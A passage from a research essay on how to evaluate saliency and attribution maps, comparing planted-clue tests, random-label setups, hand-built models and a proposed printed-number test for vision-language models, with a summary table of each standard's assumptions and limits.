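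They also tested attention in a small text model. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the model must have used these words to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Yet the words received 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the text.

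Zhou, Booth and colleagues measure the share of a map that falls in the altered area, so they don't penalise a map for marking only the part of a watermark that the model uses. A later paper, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), is less careful. It places filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds and assumes that the model's evidence coincides with the shape. But a model could recognise a triangle by one corner, in which case a map that marked only that corner would be correct and still get a poor score.

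Building the model by hand removes this uncertainty. The researchers behind *XAI-Units* (2025) do so because a trained model may not follow the features they planted. *ShapBPT* (2026) uses an extreme case, a model whose output is the fraction of an object's pixels that are visible:

$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Here $G$ is the set of the object's pixels and $S$ is the set of visible pixels. Each pixel of the object contributes exactly $1/|G|$, whatever else is visible, and all other pixels contribute nothing, so the correct saliency map is unambiguous. A deletion test works perfectly on this model because it lacks the properties that make such tests hard to interpret. It has no redundant evidence and no interactions between pixels, and the unnatural look of a half-deleted image can't affect its output.

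### From planted marks to natural pictures

A planted mark is usually a single, local and conspicuous clue, whereas the evidence in a photograph is more often many weak clues that overlap and partly duplicate one another. A method may find the mark only because it is conspicuous. Clark and colleagues' maps highlighted a watermark even for models that had never learned to use it, but did so much less when the researchers reversed the brightness values so that bright pixels had low numbers. A test with a planted mark therefore needs a second model that has been exposed to the mark but does not benefit from using it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a more gradual test, which varies the share of training pictures containing the shortcut from none to all. As the model comes to rely on the shortcut, the map should attribute less importance to the real content.

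The usual defence of artificial tests is that they work like a laboratory. *AttributionLab* concedes that its settings may look primitive beside real data, but recommends them for examining a method before anyone relies on it. This defence is convincing when a method fails, because there is little reason to trust a method with ten clues if it can't find the only clue a model has. Even a failure needs careful interpretation, though, because the maps that Zimmermann and Boussard tested did worst on the blank pages least like the models' training data. Success on an artificial test carries over less well, especially from a small classifier with two labels to a VLM that mixes information between patches and can answer partly from the question.

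The same idea could be adapted to VLMs without retraining them. A researcher could print an arbitrary number at a random place on a chart, ask the model to read it, and then change the number. If the answer changes to match every time, the model must be using that spot, because neither the question nor the rest of the chart can supply the number. The researcher could then run deletion tests with several replacements for the deleted pixels, to see which give the best score to a map that marks the number. This would test the deletion test itself, but only for reading, not for comparing bars.

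| Standard | What it fixes | What it assumes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | How the output responds to one series of damaged pictures | The damage only removes information | Whether deletion effects are the right thing to map |
| Human boxes | Where people see the evidence | The model uses the same evidence | What the model used |
| Expert boxes checked by editing | A region that changes this model's answer when edited | The edits are clean, and the whole box counts as evidence | Redundant evidence, the reasons for wrong answers, or which part of the box matters |
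| Planted word in a grid | Where the evidence is in the picture | The model uses it | Whether a miss is the map's fault or the model's |
| Random labels with a planted mark | The area that an accurate model must use | The labels leave no other clue | How a method copes with many weak, natural clues |
| Hand-built model | The exact contribution of every pixel | Real models behave similarly | How a method performs on a trained VLM |
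| Printed number that the researcher changes | A spot that the answer follows | Reading a number is like the task of interest | How the model compares or combines what it reads |
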